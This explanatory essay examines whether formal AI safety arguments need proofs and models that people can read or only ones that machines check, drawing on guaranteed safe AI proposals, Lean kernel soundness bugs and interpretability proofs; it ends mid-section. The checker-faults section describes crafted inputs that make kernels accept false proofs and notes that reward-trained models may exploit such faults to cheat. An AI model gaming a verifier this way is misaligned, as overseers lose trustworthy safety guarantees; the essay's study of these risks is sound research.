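# Whether AI safety arguments need models that people can read or only models that machines can check

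## What a formal safety argument contains, and what it means to read or check it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must already pass rigorous safety certification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should meet standards at least as strict once as much depends on them. AI developers today rely mostly on tests. They try a system on many inputs, or have people attack it, and fix the problems they find. Some researchers want to add mathematical proofs. They would write a model of the world in which the system acts and a formal statement of what counts as safe, then prove that the system satisfies the statement in that model. A computer program can check such a proof line by line.

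A person may need to understand some parts of a formal safety argument, while a program's check may be enough for others. Which parts a person must understand has become a practical question, because AI systems now write proofs and models too large for anyone to read.

The clearest examples so far come from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had produced it with Claude, the company's AI model, in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. No person can digest that much code, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared full confidence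 in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In the same month, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of checked code. World models could grow similarly long. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as computer programs, since engineers may be unable to model an economy or an ecosystem accurately by hand.

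Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, accept proofs that are too complex for people to devise. Under their plan, AI may write software and the proof that it is safe, but not the program that checks the proof, and people control the specification. They argue that checking a proof takes little computation and that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. DeMillo and Lipton have opposed such ideas since 1979. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they hold that a theorem should be believed only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their shared knowledge, and they call collections of proofs that have not gone through this process "dead logical artifacts".

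### The parts of the argument

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for proposals that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier to reach a quantitative safety guarantee. The world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification is a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

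Their definition requires the specification to encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative result, which can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or a guarantee that holds in the limit as computation continues. The world model must cover every potential future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification, and it should err on the side of caution where feasible.

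Without a world model, a specification can only constrain the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. "Never command a speed above one metre per second" is such a rule. "Hurt nobody" needs a world model, because whether a command hurts somebody depends on what happens after the system issues it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with two of the paper's co-authors, Nora Ammann explained that this world model is separate from the AI system and from any internal model of the world the system may have. The AI proposes an action or a plan, the verifier uses the world model to work out what could follow, and the action goes ahead only if the chance of a violation is below an agreed threshold.

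An appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* puts this in symbols. Let S be the set of possible states of the world, A the set of actions the AI system can take, and O the set of observations it can make. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of its subsets.

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. This is the AI system.
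- A world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability of an accident.
- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and may return a range instead of a single value.

The four together form a guaranteed safe AI system if V(π, m) lies in a permissible set, such as all values up to 1%. The world model returns a set of distributions because engineers often cannot justify a single probability. If they know only that a corridor is occupied between 10% and 20% of the time, the model can include the whole range, and the verifier must produce a bound that holds for every value in it.

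Every value in this definition depends on m, but the definition includes no comparison between m and the world. Engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification, and "validation" for checking that the specification and the model are the right ones. A correct proof completes the verification but doesn't validate the specification or the model.

In the strictest versions, the verifier produces a certificate, which is a proof or other mathematical object that anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a certificate only if every step follows the rules. Because such programs exist, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that people need to understand only the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long, and not the system or its proof. But they say the world model should ideally be interpretable and understandable.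 They also rank world models, specifications and verifiers on scales of increasing rigour, and inspection by people appears as a mark of quality somewhere on each scale.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct, without proof, for the guarantee to hold. It includes the proof checker and the computer that runs it. Either can be faulty. Hindustan Times notes that Lean, like any other software, has had bugs, and Xena's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a false theorem. The trusted base also includes the world model and the meanings of its terms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance about the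 behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. Ammann argues that the approach at least puts the assumptions in writing, where outsiders can challenge them. The assumptions behind black-box tests are harder to find.

### Four meanings of "readable"

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, looks back on a 1980s doctoral thesis about what it means to understand a program. Part of his evidence came from transcripts of programmers thinking aloud while they maintained software. Someone who is about to change a program needs more from it than legible characters. "Human-readable" can refer to at least four abilities, and an object may allow one of them but rule out another.

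The weakest is inspection, which means that a person can open the file and look at any line. All 17 million lines of Alpöge's proof can be inspected this way, and so could a printout of the billions of numbers inside a neural network.

An object is readable in a stronger sense if a competent person can predict what it implies before running it or seeing the result. Safety arguments mostly need this kind of readability, and from here on "human-readable" means this unless qualified. Whether an object is human-readable always depends on the question. For example, someone who has learned the rules of chess can predict whether a move is legal but may have no idea who will win.

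People can also split up the work of auditing an object, so that someone understands each part even though no one understands the whole. Leo de Moura, the developer of Lean, expects researchers to make progress with long machine-written proofs in this way, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese-language summary of interviews. The method is weakest where the parts have to fit together. Carina Hong, the head of Axiom Math, told Mehta that when results build on one another "you want the definitions to not fight with each other", and an auditor who sees one definition at a time may miss such a conflict.

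Finally, people can examine an object without reading it, by giving it example cases and judging the answers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help people choose between two candidate specifications by generating cases on which the two differ. A doctor who can't follow the formulas might still see which answer is wrong. This method covers only the cases that a person or program thinks to try, a limitation that Dalrymple and colleagues also criticize in testing.

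A formal proof can become easier to read after its release. According to HeadTopics, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, distinguishes proofs that people cannot understand because they are poorly explained from proofs so complex that a lifetime would not be enough to read them. Alpöge's proof turned out to be at least partly of the first kind. He had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later withdrew the figure as a joke and admitted that much of the code was probably unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives 60,000 pages. On 25 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the code, one of about 300,000 lines, written for readability, and one of about 76,000, less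 than half a percent of the original. Length and difficulty are evidently separate, and even these versions are not easy to understand. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing an account of the ideas for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

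### What a machine can check

An object is machine-checkable if its author has stated it formally enough for a program to decide whether the evidence for it is valid. For mathematical proofs, the standard is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits David Hilbert with defining a proof as a finite sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom of logic from a fixed list or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ".

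A program can apply this test without understanding the subject. It looks up each line in the list of axioms, and if the line is absent, it searches the earlier lines for a matching pair. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed.

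The test requires somebody to fix the language, axioms and rules in advance, and the claim to be written in the same language as the evidence. An argument can pass even if its claim isn't the one people had in mind. The Lean and Mathlib communities treated checking this as a separate job when they examined Alpöge's code. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the library's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools then confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. People therefore had to read only the statement, while programs checked the 17 million lines. A safety proof would need the same division of labour, but no library has a comparable definition of "harm" that experts have already agreed on.

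On the day of its release, then, a machine could check Alpöge's proof, but people could not read it in the sense of prediction or even of an audit in parts. The reverse case is more familiar. Any adult understands the rule "The chatbot must never give harmful advice" well enough to apply it to most conversations, but no program can decide whether a chatbot complies with it. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a formal version is hard to write because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and because "harm" has disputed borderline cases.

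Ordinary mathematical papers are also written for human readers, and a checker cannot process them, so errors can remain in them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Xena reports that around 45% of them came with some Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three of the papers without code.

Some projects produce two texts, one for people to read and one for machines to check. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and separate Lean certificates, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Axiom Math's 16 million lines of code likewise accompany the 7,654 pages that mathematicians wrote. The checker examines only the code, so a reader who trusts the prose because the code passed is assuming that the two correspond.

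*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) similarly proposes that AI agents learn world models that are "formally analyzable" as well as predictive, so that a program can reason about them and calculate guarantees. A program might be able to analyze such a model even if no person could understand it. Being analyzable or understandable also doesn't guarantee that a model describes the world accurately.

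### A robot in a hospital corridor

An invented example lets us follow one argument through all its parts. A delivery robot in a hospital crosses a corridor 200 times a day. At each crossing, a person is present with probability 0.2. When a person is present, the robot's detector misses them with probability 0.0005. A miss leads to a collision with probability 0.05; otherwise the person steps aside or the robot passes clear by chance. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of a collision in a day.

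In this model a collision requires a person, a miss and bad luck together, so the probability for one crossing is

0.2 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 0.000005,

or five in a million. For the whole day the proof uses a standard inequality, the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Hence

P(collision in a day) ≤ 200 × 0.000005 = 0.001,

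which is 0.1%, a tenth of what the specification allows. The step from one crossing to 200 does not assume that crossings are independent of one another. If they are, the exact figure is 1 − (1 − 0.000005)²⁰⁰, or about 0.09995%, so the inequality gives away almost nothing. In the notation of the formal definition, the verifier returns the range from 0 to 0.001, and the permissible set runs from 0 to 0.01.

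Anyone with a pencil can check this certificate. Whatever doubts remain about the robot therefore concern something other than the proof, and there is plenty to doubt. The bound holds only if all of the following are true:

- The robot makes no more than 200 crossings a day.
- The three probabilities are correct for this hospital, during visiting hours as well as at night, and they stay correct. Staff who grow used to the robot may stop stepping out of its way.
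- The robot never hits a person whom the detector has seen. Its brakes always work and it always stops in time.
- The miss rate covers groups. With four people in the corridor the detector has four chances to miss somebody.
- "Person" in the model covers everyone who uses the corridor, including a child, a patient in a wheelchair and someone who has fainted on the floor.
- "Collision" covers the contact that the hospital wants to prevent, for example when the robot pushes a trolley into someone.
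- The software and sensors on the robot are the ones that the model describes.

Some of these can be tested while the system is running. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that operators monitor it for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and that a safe backup take over if any appear. The robot should meet about 40 occupied crossings a day, so a week of counting would show if the figure for how often people are present is badly wrong. But the model predicts a missed person only once in 50 days, so checking whether one miss in twenty ends in a collision would take much longer.

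The 1% daily limit is also open to question. If days are independent, a robot that just meets it has about a 97% chance of at least one collision in a year, and a robot at the certified 0.1% a day has about a 31% chance. Verification shows only that 0.1% is within the limit. Deciding whether a hospital should accept either risk is part of validation, as is noticing that no rule covers, say, a robot that blocks the corridor during an emergency.

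For each part of a formal safety argument, we can ask separately whether people need to be able to read it or only machines need to be able to check it. One such part is the set of "groundings", which link symbols in the formal model, such as "person", to the things in the world they are meant to refer to.

| Object | In the hospital example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| System | The robot's detector and control software | Does anyone have to understand how it works, if a proof covers what it does? |
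| Proof | The multiplication and the union bound | Does a person have to follow it, or is a checker's acceptance enough? |
| World model | The three probabilities, the number of crossings and the way they combine | Does a person have to be able to predict what it implies? |
| Specification | At most a 1% chance of a collision in a day | Can a program establish that it matches what people want? |
| Groundings | What "person" and "collision" refer to | Who or what confirms that the symbols pick out the right things? |
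| Other assumptions | Working brakes, unchanged software, a sound proof checker | Who finds the assumptions that nobody wrote down? |

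## Proofs that a machine checks and no person reads

The certificate for the hospital robot fits on one line, but a proof about a more capable system could run to millions of lines that nobody would read. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk about his work with Omohundro, Tegmark (2023) asks how people can trust an AI, the tool it builds and the proof it supplies if all three are too long to comprehend. His answer has three premises.

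1. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Tegmark compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. It may take very long, but anyone can recognise a needle once somebody holds it up.
2. A program that checks proofs can be short enough for a person to understand completely. He cites one of 350 lines.
3. The checker's verdict depends only on the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people can rely on a checked proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it.

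If all three hold, people don't need to read the system or the proof, as long as they understand the checker and know what they have asked it to check.

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, accept this argument, although their scale of verifiers puts readable proofs at the top. A level 0 verifier gives no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly systematic tests. At levels 6 and 7, the procedure would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 8 a formula gives the share it has covered so far. A level 9 verifier produces a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure, relative to the world model, is never higher than the reported figure. Level 10 also requires a proof concise enough for people to understand and check.

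According to a footnote, formal proofs don't have to meet the extra requirement, and "level 9 suffices" for them. Level 10 is still useful when a bound comes without a certificate. If a program prints only "at most 0.1%", someone has to either follow the reasoning behind the figure or trust the whole program that computed it.

### How a checker reaches its verdict

Modern proof assistants separate the programs that search for proofs from the program that accepts them. Paulson (2017), in *Computational Logic*, credits Robin Milner with pioneering this approach in LCF, where users can add their own proof-building code without endangering correctness. In such systems, a program can create a theorem only by calling a few trusted functions, each of which applies a rule of logic. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes Lean's different design, in which the search program writes out a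 complete certificate and a separate program, the kernel, then checks it.

Lean's kernel treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". Suppose an AI submits a function that takes a pair, h, and returns its second half followed by its first. The kernel checks this function in the following steps.

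1. It records the assumption that h is a proof of "A and B".
2. It applies the rule for taking pairs apart. The second half of h is a proof of B, and the first half is a proof of A.
3. It applies the rule for building pairs. The new pair is a proof of "B and A".
4. It concludes that the whole function proves "if A and B, then B and A".
5. It compares this result with the statement that the AI was supposed to prove. They match, so the kernel accepts.

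If the AI had not swapped the halves, step 4 would have produced "if A and B, then A and B", and the comparison would have failed. The procedure does not depend on how the AI found the function. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that the software that helps people and AI systems construct proofs does not have to be free of errors, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that results.

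George Necula applied the same principle to software from untrusted sources in his 1998 thesis on proof-carrying code. A producer sends a program with a proof that it obeys some rule, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The receiving computer does not need to trust the producer. It derives from the program's instructions a logical statement that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the rule, and then checks that the proof establishes this statement. If somebody tampers with the program on the way, the computer derives a different statement, and the old proof usually no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the rule.

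Necula's rules were modest, but Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to powerful AI and to build hardware that runs only code with a valid proof. They expect most of this code to be conventional software that implements what neural networks have discovered, because they consider the networks too messy to verify easily.

### Certificates that a neural network learns

A conventional proof may be infeasible for some systems, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. Ammann proposes "neural certificates" for such cases in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British government-funded research programme that she directs. An AI does the difficult search for a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system behaves well, and a small trusted program checks the object. Her main example is the Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system settles into a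 steady state.

Suppose the hospital robot has drifted x centimetres from the centre line of the corridor, and its controller halves the error at every step, so that x becomes 0.5x. Let V(x) = x². On the centre line V is zero, and everywhere else it is positive. After one step its value is

V(0.5x) = (0.5x)² = 0.25x²,

so V falls by 0.75x² unless the robot is already on the line. From a starting error of 8 centimetres, x runs through 8, 4, 2, 1 and V through 64, 16, 4, 1. After n steps V has shrunk by a factor of 4ⁿ. It approaches zero, and the robot therefore returns to the line.

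The checker only has to confirm that V is zero at zero, positive elsewhere and lower after each step. None of these conditions requires V to involve squares, so V could be a neural network with 10,000 weights that an AI has trained for the purpose and that no person can interpret.

A program can't try every value of x, but it can check a whole interval at once. For example, errors between 1 and 1.1 centimetres shrink to between 0.5 and 0.55 one step later. By carrying upper and lower limits through the layers of the network, the checker can calculate the lowest value V could have on the first interval and the highest it could have on the second. For V = x², these are 1 and 0.3025. V therefore falls for every error in the first interval, because the second number is smaller.

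If each interval ends 10% above its starting point, 73 of them cover the range from 0.01 to 10 centimetres on one side of the line. The checker stops short of zero because V changes too little there for the limits to stop overlapping. When every interval passes, V falls by at least some fixed amount at each step within the range. V can't keep falling like this forever, so the robot must come within 0.01 centimetres of the line. This guarantee is slightly weaker than the one for x², but it doesn't require anyone to understand V.

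The computation this method needs grows quickly with the number of quantities in the system. About 150 intervals are enough for one quantity, but a system with six would need over ten trillion boxes if the checker divided each range in the same way. Better methods use larger boxes where V falls steeply. But checking a certificate of this kind can still take too much computation, even if finding one is harder.

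An engineer also learns less from an unreadable V. Suppose worn wheels weaken the controller, so that x becomes 0.9x instead of 0.5x. With V = x², a line of algebra shows that V falls to 0.81x², so the robot still returns to the line. If x becomes 1.1x, V rises to 1.21x² and the certificate fails. If V is a neural network, the engineer has to run the checker again for each case.

### What checking costs, and when no proof turns up

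Formal proofs can also take a lot of computing to check. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below $10^{14}$* (2026) concerns a claim about whole numbers, and its certificates need about 46 hours of processor time. That is practical for a single theorem but would be less practical for a robot that needed a new proof before every action.

People sometimes bypass the kernel to save time. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses a command that makes Lean run a compiled program and accept its answer without a kernel check. Trusting the proof then also means trusting Lean's compiler, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. In a deliberate test with a toy checker, an outdated compiled library made Lean accept a proof of "False", a statement that is false by definition. Mathlib does not admit proofs that use this command. Re-checking without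 the command took 45 to 200 times as long and covered only 382 of 744 selected batches. A second version of the proof avoids the problem by having the kernel evaluate every check.

A safety proof may also be too long to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that, because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property either can be proved or can be violated. In principle, a proof could go through every state, but one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and there may be no shorter proof.

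In *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Kang and Kim (2026) explain that one working attack is enough to show that a program has a weakness, just as one valid proof is enough to show that a theorem is provable. Showing that no attack exists requires a proof, because it means ruling out infinitely many cases. They show that for problems no program can decide in general, a search with a limited budget that concludes nothing exists whenever it finds nothing will be wrong infinitely often, however good the AI that proposes the candidates. If a search finds no safety proof, the system may be unsafe or the search may have ended too early. A rule against running anything without a proof, which Tegmark and Omohundro favour for powerful hardware, would therefore also block some safe systems.

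### Faults in the checkers

The second and third premises need a checker that is small and correct. Tegmark's 350-line program checks proofs in Metamath, whose rules do little more than substitute one expression for another. Most of the recent AI-written proofs are in Lean, which has a richer logic and a more complicated kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a fault in the kernel can be disastrous, because anyone who obtains a proof of "False" can derive every other statement from it. An AI with such a proof could certify that any system meets any specification.

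Researchers found several faults of this kind in 2026. With the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, Patrick Hulin discovered the first to be fixed that summer (Lean release notes, 22 July 2026). Only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to cheat. Ramana Kumar discovered a more serious fault (Lean release notes, 28 July 2026). When the kernel processed certain nested data definitions, it lost track of some parameters and never checked them.

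Kumar's "proof" was a supposed refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and, for odd numbers, tripling and adding one. The file passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker that another developer had written independently. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* also describes the episode and adds that soundness bugs have occurred in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

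Adversarial testing with AI uncovered three more soundness faults, which Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026 list as fixed. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another, using the company's internal models. According to Lean, it arose from a shortcut in the kernel, which often has to decide whether two expressions are equal. The kernel's procedure never declares unequal expressions equal, but it misses some true equalities. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it found and combined them, so that a = b and b = c gave a = c. This reasoning is sound, but it made the answer for a and c depend on which comparisons the kernel had already made. A carefully constructed input used this inconsistency to derive "False".

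DeMillo and Lipton regard these faults as evidence against the whole enterprise, and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with the phrase "summer of Lean soundness bugs". Lean's developers responded with fixes and more independent checkers. Lean (2026) lists four kernels in three programming languages, and any disagreement between them can reveal a bug that testing one alone would miss. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents a kernel written in Lean that runs only 20% to 50% slower than the original and can re-check all of Mathlib. Because it is written in Lean, researchers can also prove theorems about the kernel itself, and have begun to.

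Lean's documentation recommends the tool comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The user first writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it to a simple format and replays it through Lean's kernel outside the sandbox. It also checks that the proof establishes the user's statement and relies only on permitted axioms. According to the documentation, if the user adds nanoda, a second kernel, the guarantee requires only one of the two kernels to be correct.

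A second checker protects better against random mistakes than against an adversary. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If the prover makes random mistakes, both checkers will accept about one faulty proof in a million. But an adversary can search for a file that both wrongly accept, as Kumar did.

The third premise therefore holds only while the checker has no fault that the prover can find. The prover doesn't need to be malicious in any ordinary sense to exploit one. One of the bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a wager among people outside the big AI companies, points out that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results that pass a check, regularly produces models that cheat. He sees no reason to expect an exception for Lean. Under such training, a fault in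 the kernel becomes another way to earn the reward. AI has been useful for attacking checkers, and the same abilities have helped developers find and repair faults.

### Somebody has to read the statement

Even with a perfect checker, a person must still judge what has been proved. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack explained that a simple program can check whether a text is a valid formal proof, but someone has to read the final formula to judge, informally, whether it means what people say it means. That reader can skip every intermediate step but must understand the definitions the formula uses and any others they depend on.

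*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) follows this division in a project that covers software and chip design. No person reviews any proof, and the human reviewer checks only whether the proof passed and whether the statement is the intended one. Lean's kernel could not check every link in the hardware chain, so the project used other automated tools for two links.

In an experiment reported in *Algebraic World Model* (2026), researchers planted errors in formal models of games and in the proofs about them, then ran a simple Python checker and a more thorough procedure based on Lean. Both rejected all 12 invalid certificates but missed the errors in the models' rules, because a proof about the wrong game can still be valid. The Lean procedure included a separate audit, which flagged six theorems that were true only because their conditions could never be met. Software can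 therefore detect some errors in statements, but detecting others requires knowing what the author meant. For example, members of the Lean community (2026) noticed that a claimed Lean proof about fluid flow allowed the region containing the fluid to be empty.

AI-written mathematics has given people more of this reading to do. According to *Formalization of Erdős problems*, the first public version of Aristotle, a system that the company Harmonic released in 2025, could only fill gaps in proofs of statements that someone had already formalised. In June 2026, Tao reported that AI was completing almost all the formalisation tasks in one of his projects within hours. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports that volunteers had needed weeks for such tasks shortly before.

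OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 came from an internal model that the company had given roughly 4,000 problems. The company's catalogue of Lean code includes a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Kang and Kim note that the catalogue gives its review status as "unchecked". Anyone with a computer can rerun the proofs in Lean, but somebody still has to compare the formal statements with the theorems in hundreds of manuscripts.

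### Does anyone need to understand the proof?

Philosophers began to argue about proofs that nobody can read after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked.

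In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if a mathematician can go through all of it and confirm that it is correct. Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem failed this test. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admired a genius named Simon that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He argued that appealing to a computer has the same form. We may have good evidence that computers are reliable, but that evidence comes from experience, so mathematics would now rest partly on experiment. In 2008 Georges Gonthier published a formal, machine-checked proof of the theorem, based on a simpler computer-assisted proof that other mathematicians had found in the 1990s. Gonthier's proof settled doubts about the theorem, but nobody can survey it either.

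Tymoczko's conclusion is less troubling for safety than it was for mathematics, because the hospital's guarantee already depends on how often a detector missed people in trials. A small chance that the checker is faulty adds one more empirical risk.

DeMillo and Lipton made a more directly relevant objection with Alan Perlis, also in 1979. They argued that proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody would discuss, reuse and correct them as mathematicians do with theorems. Advocates of checking can answer that a kernel finds missing steps more reliably than a reader does. Some mathematicians have used formal proof for this purpose. Computational Complexity (2026), a computer science blog, recalls that Thomas Hales wanted to convince the world of his proof about the densest way to stack spheres, and that Peter Scholze wanted to convince himself of one of his results.

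Readers notice when a result is too good to be true. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in its text handling, outside the kernel. Anyone who knows how much work the real proof took will be suspicious. A false proof that a new robot is safe would raise no such suspicion, because it confirms what the developer hoped and expected. Safety reviewers therefore have more reason than mathematicians to look for faults in the checker before they see a strange result.

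Mathematicians also want understanding from a proof. In a discussion among the Lean community (2025), Tao distinguished a result from the understanding that people traditionally gain while proving it. Machine-written proofs can establish the result without providing that understanding, which a mathematician may regard as a serious loss even if the theorem is certainly true. But a hospital doesn't need new ideas from the proof about its robot, and if the model, the statement and the checker are all correct, understanding the proof won't make a collision any less likely.

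Understanding a proof is useful when conditions change. Someone who has read the robot's certificate knows that the bound is proportional to the number of crossings, so if the hospital doubles them to 400 a day, the bound rises to 0.2%, still well below the limit. They also know that the argument doesn't assume crossings are independent, so it still holds on a crowded afternoon that affects many crossings at once, as long as the stated probabilities remain correct. With a proof of a million lines, the hospital would need to run the verifier again, and until it finished, the staff would have to decide whether to stop the robot or let it continue without a valid certificate.

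## Explanations of neural networks that only a machine evaluates

Before anyone can check a proof about a neural network, a person or a machine has to find it. The simplest method is to run the network on every possible input and count the mistakes, which requires no understanding of the network. But there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so a useful guarantee about a language model has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Such a guarantee is possible only if the network has some structure, for example if it treats large groups of inputs alike.

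The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubts that people will ever fully understand the structure of large networks, and doesn't think they need to. It wants one algorithm to find a formal explanation of a network's behaviour and another to evaluate that explanation. ARC has also funded an experiment in which researchers turned their own understanding of small networks into formal proofs.

### Short proofs about small networks

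In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each network had to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could test every one to find the true accuracy and compare it with the accuracy that shorter proofs guarantee.

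They then worked out from the networks' weights how the networks solve the task, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number they attend to most. When the input is 12, 40, 7 and 25, a typical network gives the 40 over a hundred million times as much attention as the 25.

This knowledge lets a proof skip inputs. The "cubic" proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, tests only inputs with at most three different numbers. The researchers proved that a network that is right on simpler inputs such as (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25) must also be right on (12, 40, 7, 25), because attention takes weighted averages. "Sub-cubic" proofs use more of the interpretation to group inputs and assume the worst case within each group.

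| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Tightest sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. It guarantees only 34.9% accuracy without a trick that relies on knowing which parts of the network barely vary.

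Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer "unexplained dimensions", which are the free parameters that someone would still have to measure to describe the network completely if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. The guaranteed accuracy also depended on how well the interpretation fit the network. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number, and at the same length, these proofs guaranteed higher accuracy for networks that came closer to this pattern. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit to the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy.

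Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to settle a dispute between two teams that had published different explanations of how small networks learn to combine rearrangements of objects. Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful lower bound on accuracy from either explanation. Their own explanation covered structure that both teams had missed. For rearrangements of five objects, a check based on it ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Their verifier accepts any explanation as input. If the explanation is wrong, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it will never exceed the true accuracy.

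An explanation can also satisfy people while leaving out part of the mechanism. Researchers had described an intuitive algorithm in networks that do clock arithmetic, but according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), they had treated one component as a black box. A later analysis described this component by listing its output for every input, which is accurate but no shorter than the behaviour it describes. The 2024 paper explains that the component approximates an integral, and Wu and colleagues note that this insight leads to error bounds that take much less computation.

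### Why ARC does not rely on proofs

All these proofs have to allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If nothing is known about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 100, even though the total will typically be about 1 if the signs are unrelated. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. When they simplified each of four matrices separately, the proven limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

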